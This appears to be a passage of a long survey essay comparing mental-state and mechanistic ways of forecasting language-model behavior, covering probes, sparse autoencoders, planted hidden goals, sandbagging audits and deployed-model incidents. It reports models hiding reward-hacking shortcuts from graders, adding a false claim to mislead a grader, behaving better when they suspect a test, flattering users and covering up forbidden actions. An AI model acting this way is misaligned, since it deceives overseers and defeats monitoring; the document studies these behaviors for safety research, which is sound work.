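This ranks the connections by importance for each version of the task. If the rankings for two versions are closely correlated, the model is using much the same circuit for both.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, using 64 versions of the task that differed in how many digits each number had. The circuits fell into about five groups. The model tended to use different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although someone who understands addition knows that the order makes no difference. When it added a six-digit number and a three-digit number, it was right 63% of the time if the six-digit number came first and 41% of the time if the three-digit number did.

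Whether a model should use consistent circuits across versions of an input depends on the task. Adding parentheses to an expression such as "not not True" doesn't change its value, so a model should be able to use the same circuit with or without them. Another small model, phi-1.5, used noticeably different circuits, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and", however, parentheses can change the value, so different circuits may be appropriate. A forecaster therefore has to know the task well enough to say which versions a model should treat alike.

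Sun's results explain uneven performance better than they predict it. To measure the circuit for sums of a given length, a researcher needs examples of those sums and their answers, and could use the same examples to measure the model's accuracy directly.

### Robust and spurious answers in mathematics

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that sets a similar problem for much more capable models. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve problems like those set for the best young mathematicians. Entrants to the competition receive a problem that a model has solved correctly and have to predict whether it will still succeed when the problem is changed, for example by altering the side lengths of a triangle. An answer counts as spurious if the model fails on most of the altered versions, and otherwise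 as robust. Entrants may use the model's parameters, its activations or its token probabilities.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the last input token was right 58.37% of the time (±7.5 points), barely better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69.23% of the time (± about 10 points). The better method relied on the model's uncertainty and did not identify a mechanism. The organizers planned to publish a final leaderboard on December 1, 2026, and to hold a workshop on December 11 or 12. They do not appear to have released final results by December 5.

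One entry suggests that forecasters may be able to do well on this task without learning how a model reasons. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that estimates a problem's difficulty from the model's activations while it processes the prompt. The entrants trained the probe to predict how long a different model would reason about each problem, without using robustness labels. They predicted whether an answer was robust by comparing the probe's estimate with a threshold.

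When the entrants steered the model, the probe's reading changed but the length of the model's reasoning did not. The probe seems to detect difficulty without measuring whatever determines how long the model reasons, although a stronger intervention might have had an effect. The labels also seem to depend more on the problem than on the model. In all 20 cases where two of the four open models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. If this holds more widely, a forecaster could make much the same prediction by judging the problem's difficulty, without examining the model. But the organizers' labeled data contained only 71 examples from 36 problems, too few to establish this.

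### Sparse features against simpler probes

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a few active features, could in principle work well on unfamiliar inputs. If one feature stands for "living room", it should respond to living rooms in any kind of text, whereas an ordinary probe may learn coincidental patterns in its training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they tried several kinds of probe, picked the one that did best on practice data and scored it on the test. They then measured whether including probes based on sparse features among the options improved the test score. With plenty of data, they picked a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes lowered the average score slightly. Sparse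 features also gave no advantage when data was scarce or unbalanced.

The results on unfamiliar inputs matter most for forecasting. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the inputs in eight of the tasks, for instance by translating the text or altering the spelling of names. Probes based on sparse features often did worse on these inputs than logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight features that best separated the training examples was for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score on the changed inputs by 0.024, which suggests that irrelevant features were part of the problem.

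These tasks involved classifying text rather than predicting what a model would do, but forecasting behavior from a feature also requires the feature to be reliable on unfamiliar text. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use a hypothetical example to explain why this is difficult. Suppose that in a translation model's training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that activates for male doctors and leads the model to choose masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example from that text can show which. The two interpretations lead to different predictions when the model translates a sentence about a female doctor.

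Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. They argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict failures before anyone observes them.

### Right answers and choices

Most of these methods forecast whether an answer will be correct, which leaves out much of what people want to know about an agent. Counterfactual simulation normally starts from an answer the model has already given and estimates whether it is right. If the model has not yet answered a question about the capital of Texas, a forecaster cannot use the method to predict whether it will say "Houston" or "Dallas". Li and colleagues predicted what models would do, but they had designed the task so that two rules were the obvious candidates.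 Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions, such as whether a model would screen a patient, regardless of whether the decision was correct.

Predicting success on the Harry Potter task comes closest to predicting a choice, because the "correct" behavior is to follow an instruction. The model has the information and can either reveal it or withhold it. Huang and colleagues located a variable for refusal in layer 18, but after they reworded the question, counterfactual simulation predicted success only slightly better than confidence did, and the difference was within the margin of error.

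Researchers could try to extend the method to agents by counting behavior as "correct" when it is what the developers want. Because counterfactual simulation only needs examples of a model behaving correctly, they would not have to collect cases of blackmail before trying to predict it. But they would have to find which internal variables determine whether an assistant sends a threatening email. The right decision would also often depend on facts about the company and the people involved that no simple pair of checks could cover.

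## Direct comparisons of mental-state and mechanistic methods

To find out whether a goal or a rule describes a system better, an observer has to use both to predict the same acts. Forecasting whether an answer will be correct doesn't show which describes it better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison and scores it with probabilities.

### Agents and devices

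In this contest, an agent has a goal and usually takes the best available step toward it. A device follows a rule that links what it has just encountered to what it does next. The observer starts by giving each description a probability of one half, and then checks how probable each description made the acts that the system performed. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of agent to device = prior odds × P(acts given agent) / P(acts given device).

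Suppose the agent description gave each of five observed acts a probability of 0.9 and the device description gave each 0.6. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.6)⁵, or about 7.6, so an observer who started with even odds would now give the agent a probability of 88%. An observer who started out thinking a device ten times as likely would still favor the device, because the odds for the agent would be only 0.76 to 1. Five more acts like these would raise those odds to about 5.8 to 1, and that observer would then favor the agent.

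The observer's choice of which devices to allow can affect the odds no matter how much evidence there is. Suppose the observer splits the device's half of the prior equally between the old rule and a new one that also gives each act a probability of 0.9. The odds for the agent are then only 1.8 to 1 after five acts, and more acts of the same kind can never raise them above 2 to 1.

An observer could also consider devices that just follow a fixed list of moves. If the system had four possible moves at each of the five steps, there would be 1,024 such lists, and the observer would have to divide the prior among them before seeing any acts. The list that matches the observed acts gives them a probability of 1, but the lists together give them a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.59 for the agent. An observer who added only the matching list afterward would be choosing an explanation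 to fit the acts, like someone who credits a lectern with a desire to stay put.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent's only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, and the device could react only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the scores favored the agent by about 940 to 1. When it followed the walls, they favored the device. The researchers had not included avoiding walls as a possible goal, though someone watching might have said that the triangle wanted to do so. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. The scores strongly favored the agent if the observer allowed it to change goals, and favored the device otherwise.

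The complexity of each description also matters. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. But that short description predicts a move only for an observer who can work out which moves are good. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent if the comparison penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning.

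The observer infers the device's rule from behavior without looking inside the system, so the device in this comparison is not a mechanistic account. If the agent description fits the behavior better than the device does, that doesn't show it would also fit better than a description of the system's circuits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. For agents built on language models, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests, such as changing the agent's surroundings, with probes of the agent's activations.

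### Planted goals and secrets

Researchers can also plant a goal in a language model and see which methods help investigators find it. The investigators usually describe the goal in mental terms, such as "it wants to please reward models". These tests therefore compare different kinds of evidence for a mental description, rather than comparing a mental description with a circuit-level one.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal a goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, similar to the goal that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams of human investigators discovered the hidden goal, some by examining which sparse features were active. With only four teams, the result is weak evidence of how much access to a model's activations or training data helps.

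Anthropic later ran a similar test of natural-language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in ordinary words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Investigators examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviors, such as asking for tips. AI Beat (2026) reports that investigators using the autoencoders identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those using other interpretability methods.

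In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted knowledge in models instead of a goal. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, another followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal, and the third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing. Smith and colleagues point out that when a model only writes and never acts, it is unclear which of its conflicting statements to treat as its belief. The third model's denial is easier to interpret than most contradictions because its other answers depended on the user's gender, which gave an observer good reason to disbelieve the denial.

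A smaller AI model then tried to guess each secret. When Cywiński and colleagues questioned the models directly, the guesser identified the coded instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time with the best behavioral methods, which vary the prompt. Internal methods also helped with these two secrets, but less. Almost no method helped with the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations then. A person refusing to reveal a secret word would probably be thinking of it, but an investigator who expected the same of the model could search activations that don't contain the word. Internal methods worked better on ordinary questions, where the model had to use what it knew. To check that the signal came from the planted secret, the researchers gave the guesser the same kind of information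 from the original model, which hadn't been trained on the secret. This generally didn't help, except with the instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, sometimes given an extra tool, talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

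With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all behavioral, used a second model to write many varied prompts and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for models trained more strongly against confessing.

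Sheshadri and colleagues found that one internal tool, which steered models along a direction that separated honest from dishonest answers, lowered the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Someone who took the label "honesty" literally would have expected the steering to help.

### When a model gives its reasons

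People often predict a decision from the reasons someone gives for earlier ones. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with methods that examine a model's internals, using 720 small models. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts, following a planted rule that depended on one to four of them. A third of the models were trained to state their true rule, a third were trained to state a false rule about other facts, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

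An AI forecaster was given ten of a model's decisions and one extra source of information, and proposed a rule. Another AI model used that rule to predict the remaining decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
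| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's stated reasons gave the best forecasts when they were true and slightly worse forecasts than no explanation when they were false. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision, was useful in all three cases. It is therefore a good choice for a forecaster who doesn't know whether to trust a model's reasons.

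Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other internal methods failed. The forecaster needed to know which facts affected the model's decision, but those methods mostly revealed which facts the model was processing. Scores from relevance patching identified the facts that affected the decision with an AUROC above 0.79, compared with about 0.50 for scores from sparse features.

Knowing how a model was trained could replace much of this internal evidence. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that assumed the planted rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks. The program found trees that fit the ten decisions and predicted each new case by a vote among them. It was right 77.1% of the time for models with no explanation training and 78.5% for models trained on false explanations, almost as good as relevance patching. An investigator of a commercial model wouldn't know the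 form of the rule, but the result shows that internal methods need to beat forecasts based on a model's design as well as those based on mental states.

### Turning features into hypotheses

Investigators can use an internal tool to suggest a mental description and then test it by talking to the model. One group of models in *AuditBench* was skeptical of regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse features. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government were active, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the model's answers made the bias clear.

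Sparse features weren't essential in this case, since two behavioral tools each led to success in 15 of the 16 runs. Relevant features also weren't always enough for success. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. One of their active features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

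An investigator can also start with a mental description and test it by intervening inside the model. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of mousse. They found features whose most typical passages named the brand. Suppressing the features for each objective reduced the average rate of the planted behavior from 1.000 to 0.000, which is good evidence that the behavior depended on those features. But the researchers found the features by comparing text in which the model pursued the objective with ordinary text, so they already knew when the behavior occurred.

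Researchers can come up with many hypotheses about a model's behavior without using internal tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Internal tools may therefore be more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for generating them, if they are reliable enough.

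### When nobody planted the behavior

The success rates in these tests depend heavily on how researchers planted the behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted their training methods so that each quirk showed about equally often across methods. Investigators used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Someone who observed only behavior would attribute the same preference to all the models with a particular quirk.

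Szablewski and colleagues also found that internal methods generally worked best when investigators could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk. Developers often have no such version of a commercial model. Cywiński and colleagues had found a similar problem in an earlier draft of their experiment, where training two kinds of model with too little unrelated text made internal methods unrealistically effective.

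In most of these tests, investigators also knew that there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which investigators looked for models that hid their abilities, and some of the models were innocent. The investigators at first judged one of five models correctly, wrongly suspecting all three innocent ones. In a second phase, they judged two of five correctly.

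Karvonen and colleagues studied naturally occurring behaviors rather than planted ones. An AI agent looked for odd responses from Gemma 3 27B, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The explanation that the names misled Gemma correctly predicts this change.

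Claude Opus 4.8 then forecast whether particular edits would substantially change how often a behavior occurred. Using only the prompt and Gemma's response, it had an AUROC of 0.814. When it was also given sparse features, activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them. The forecasters could use any kind of reasoning, including reasoning about training, so the results don't show that mental descriptions were responsible for their success.

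Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools can find planted goals because such a goal often shows up in activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. For instance, *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an oracle that could tell from a model's activations on a harmless prompt that the model had been trained on risky financial advice. Ordinary mistakes, however, usually come from something in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know which part. The natural-language descriptions explicitly stated the right connection between prompt and behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behavior.

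The descriptions of Gemma's activations could also be misleading. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc". That name was the default setting of another tool listed in the prompt, and Gemma stopped choosing it when the researchers changed the setting. But the descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known name.

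Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to forecast how edits would affect their own behavior, and the forecasts improved considerably. But when the researchers trained two small models on the same data about one of them, the model predicting itself did no better than the other. The training seems to have taught general facts about the model's behavior without giving it special access to its own states.

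This test has two limits. The forecasters could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come too close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The test also covered only behaviors that someone can explain by editing a prompt. Developers most need internal tools for questions that such edits can't settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without writing this down. They already use natural-language autoencoders for such questions in pre-release audits, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

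## Reports from deployed models

When a released model misbehaves, its developer has to work out why and change something. Developers' reports show whether they thought in terms of the model's beliefs or its training, and sometimes whether anyone had predicted the behavior.

### Flattery

Language models often tell users what they want to hear. One explanation is that the model works out what the user thinks and agrees because it wants to please them. Another is that people who rated the model's answers during post-training tended to prefer agreement, so training made agreement more likely.

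In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that people comparing answers sometimes preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer, so the training account predicts that training on approval will produce some flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery. Its tests before release had not measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the other results were good and OpenAI released the update.

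OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, which made sense if the model would understand and follow them. It then restored the earlier version of the model, which required no theory of the model. The explanation based on training was more useful for deciding what to do differently in the next update.

The two descriptions are compatible, since training on approval could give a model the goal of pleasing people. But it could also produce a fixed habit of praise, like the chocolate habit in the model trained to exploit reward models. A model with that goal should stop praising a user who is clearly tired of being praised, while one with a fixed habit would continue.

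### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

On March 31, 2025, Claudius, the Claude model that ran a shop in Anthropic's offices, described a conversation about restocking with an employee who did not exist. When someone corrected it, it threatened to find another supplier and said it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blazer. When employees told it that this was impossible, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then worked out that the date was April 1, described an invented meeting at which security explained that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal.

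Nobody seems to have predicted this. Claudius's instructions described it as a digital agent, so a forecaster following Dennett's rule would have expected it to know that it had no body. Its training on human writing explains the content of the claims, but not why the episode happened on those two days rather than in the weeks before. Anthropic said it did not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

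The intentional stance worked better for prediction once the false belief was known. Someone who thinks they are human might well be alarmed and call security if their colleagues insisted they were a computer program.

Claudius also sold goods at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suspected that training it to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. In a second phase, the company used newer models, gave them better tools and made them follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business did better, but Anthropic had changed several things at once, so the improvement doesn't show which diagnosis was right.

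### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers use the term "reward hacking" for a model getting a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. As it went on, signs of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

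These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then every 100 shortcuts at the start (about 11 silent and 89 open) would have become 126 at the end (about 46 silent and 80 open). Open shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10%, while the words associated with them fell much more, so the model may have been writing less about shortcuts even when it still mentioned them.

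The effect was predictable before Google published its figures, because *The Most Forbidden Technique* had already warned developers never to train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior. It describes earlier experiments at OpenAI in almost the words that come naturally here, that the model learned to hide its intentions. Although that description is in mental terms, the prediction rests on what training rewards.

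An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 points on average and a shortcut earns 1 point, minus 0.8 if the grader notices it. The grader notices 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning and 20% of those that it doesn't. The average rewards are then

- open shortcut: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28
- honest work: 0.60
- silent shortcut: 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84.

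Training will favor silent shortcuts, although the calculation doesn't assume any intention to hide them. It assumes only that the model sometimes doesn't mention a shortcut by chance, which gives training an omission to reinforce. More careful grading could fix this, because honest work would earn more reward than silent shortcuts if the grader noticed more than half of them.

"Hiding" ordinarily implies that the model leaves something out because of what a reader would conclude from it. A model that is hiding its shortcuts should therefore mention them more freely when it has reason to think that nobody will read its reasoning, and should also conceal them elsewhere, such as in its answers to direct questions. If training only discouraged certain words in the reasoning, the model might do neither. Google's figures don't distinguish between these possibilities. They do support the claim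 that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, because in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before.

Another case provides better evidence of hiding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, despite instructions not to. It also added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Its written reasoning did not discuss a grader, but descriptions of its activations mentioned one and presented the added line as a way to mislead the grader.

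Google's remedy, a policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, follows from the training account. A developer who thought only in terms of dishonesty might have punished the model whenever its reasoning revealed concealment, which would have increased the same pressure. Anthropic has also accidentally trained on written reasoning more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that people could then mistake deliberate misbehavior for an accident, because the reasoning they use to judge a model's intentions would be misleading. Newer models may cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A developer who saw such a drop in its own tests would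 need to check that cheating had also fallen in the solutions, and not only in what the models wrote about them.

### What incident reports leave out

Incidents are poor evidence of how often a method of prediction works, because people report the cases that surprised them. Suppose users make 10,000 predictions from a model's presumed beliefs and 9,990 come true. People may report the ten failures, but nobody writes about the rest. Someone who read only the reports would conclude that the method hardly ever works. The reports also omit most cases where someone expected a side effect of training that never appeared.

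The reports also can't show that a different diagnosis would have led to a worse repair. A developer would have to try both repairs on copies of the same model to show that. Google was unusually lucky that its comparison run differed from the accidental run in roughly the way an experimenter would have chosen.

### Models that "consider" they are in a test

Developers and government testers routinely use mental words in safety testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before release, reports that in one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The word "considered" matters because it supports a prediction. A person who behaves well only because they suspect an inspection may behave badly once it is over, and testers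 worry that a model might do the same after release.

"Considered" is a weaker description than "believed". A model that lists a test as one of several possibilities may still act as if the situation were real. The word alone also doesn't show whether someone found the thought in the model's writing or inferred it from the model's activations.

Some of the institute's other terms avoid the problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. This definition implies nothing about the agent's beliefs. The paper also revisits the institute's May 2026 forecast of how the ability to oversee models was likely to erode. By December, the institute's tests indicated that this was happening, in some respects faster than expected. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming"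 for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the story a test presents. A reader can identify such reasoning in a transcript without deciding whether the model believes the story is false.

Researchers at Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of its safety tests. This suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognized that it was being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* singles out this work as an influential example.

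### Turning activations into sentences

Most of the newer evidence comes from natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made both parts from copies of the model they were studying, and rewarded them when the rebuilt activation ĥ was close to the original, h. The score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

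where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The descriptions are readable largely because the researchers first trained the copy that writes them on summaries of ordinary text, and then discouraged it from drifting too far from normal language. The first step brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

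To look for awareness of testing, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this happened in 16% of tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. It fell when the researchers rewrote tests to look more realistic, as expected if the method tracks suspicion.

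But a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is taking one. Two of 50 programming sessions by Anthropic's own staff were also flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. For the well-known programming problems, the descriptions sometimes named the set they came from, which a model could recognize without believing that it was being tested.

An experiment with Opus 4.6 comes closer to testing a belief. The model's instructions indicated that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the descriptions of one activation and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often,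 and the steering worked better than steering in a random direction. They conclude that the descriptions captured a belief about the reward that influenced the model's choice. The edit changed what the model seemed to represent about even numbers, which is closer to a proposition than an active concept is. But they also found that the model's behavior on this prompt was brittle, and people who think a belief must guide action reliably would want to see the result in other settings.

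The descriptions can also be evidence against an explanation in terms of mental states. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which looks like deception about the tool's output. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported figure, not before it, so the researchers doubted that the model had planned to deceive. An attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had outweighed the tool's.

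In another case, describing a model in terms of beliefs helped researchers find and fix a fault in its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt pointed to it. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they found such examples.

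The descriptions often contain false details, such as phrases that do not appear in the text, though claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowered the reconstruction score, so "it suspects a test" might score about as well as "this text resembles a test". If so, the score is no reason to prefer the version that mentions a mental state. Researchers could check this by rewriting many descriptions without mental verbs and measuring how much the score drops.

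A further check would be to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a similar problem in a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many points without correcting for chance. If each of 10,000 points has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond.

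### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes that aim as fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving workable. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

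Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. Models can now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure their progress.

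These decisions count against one version of the elimination claim, that mechanistic accounts have already made mental vocabulary unnecessary. Anthropic's researchers have complete access to their models and extensive experience tracing circuits, and they still ask what a model was thinking. But Lindsey puts the word in quotation marks, and someone who treats mental talk as shorthand could ask the same question. People also keep using words that the relevant science doesn't need, as gardeners do with "weed".

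The decisions are much weaker evidence about what a finished science of language models would contain. If physicists had found molecular motion too hard to study and gone back to measuring heat, that would not have shown that caloric existed. Some researchers are also still pursuing full accounts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list complete mechanistic understanding among six current directions of research.

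In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that the goal is closer than most of the field had thought. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the view that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, a view that had led researchers to study features instead of neurons, the model's own units. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary changes to the design, with the same size and training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models also have concise descriptions that predict when they activate. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these methods work on models whose designs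 are secret.

Predicting when a neuron will activate also differs from predicting what the model will do. To compare the two approaches, researchers could give one team descriptions of a model's neurons and another team sentences translated from its activations. Each team would then predict which tests the model will treat as real.
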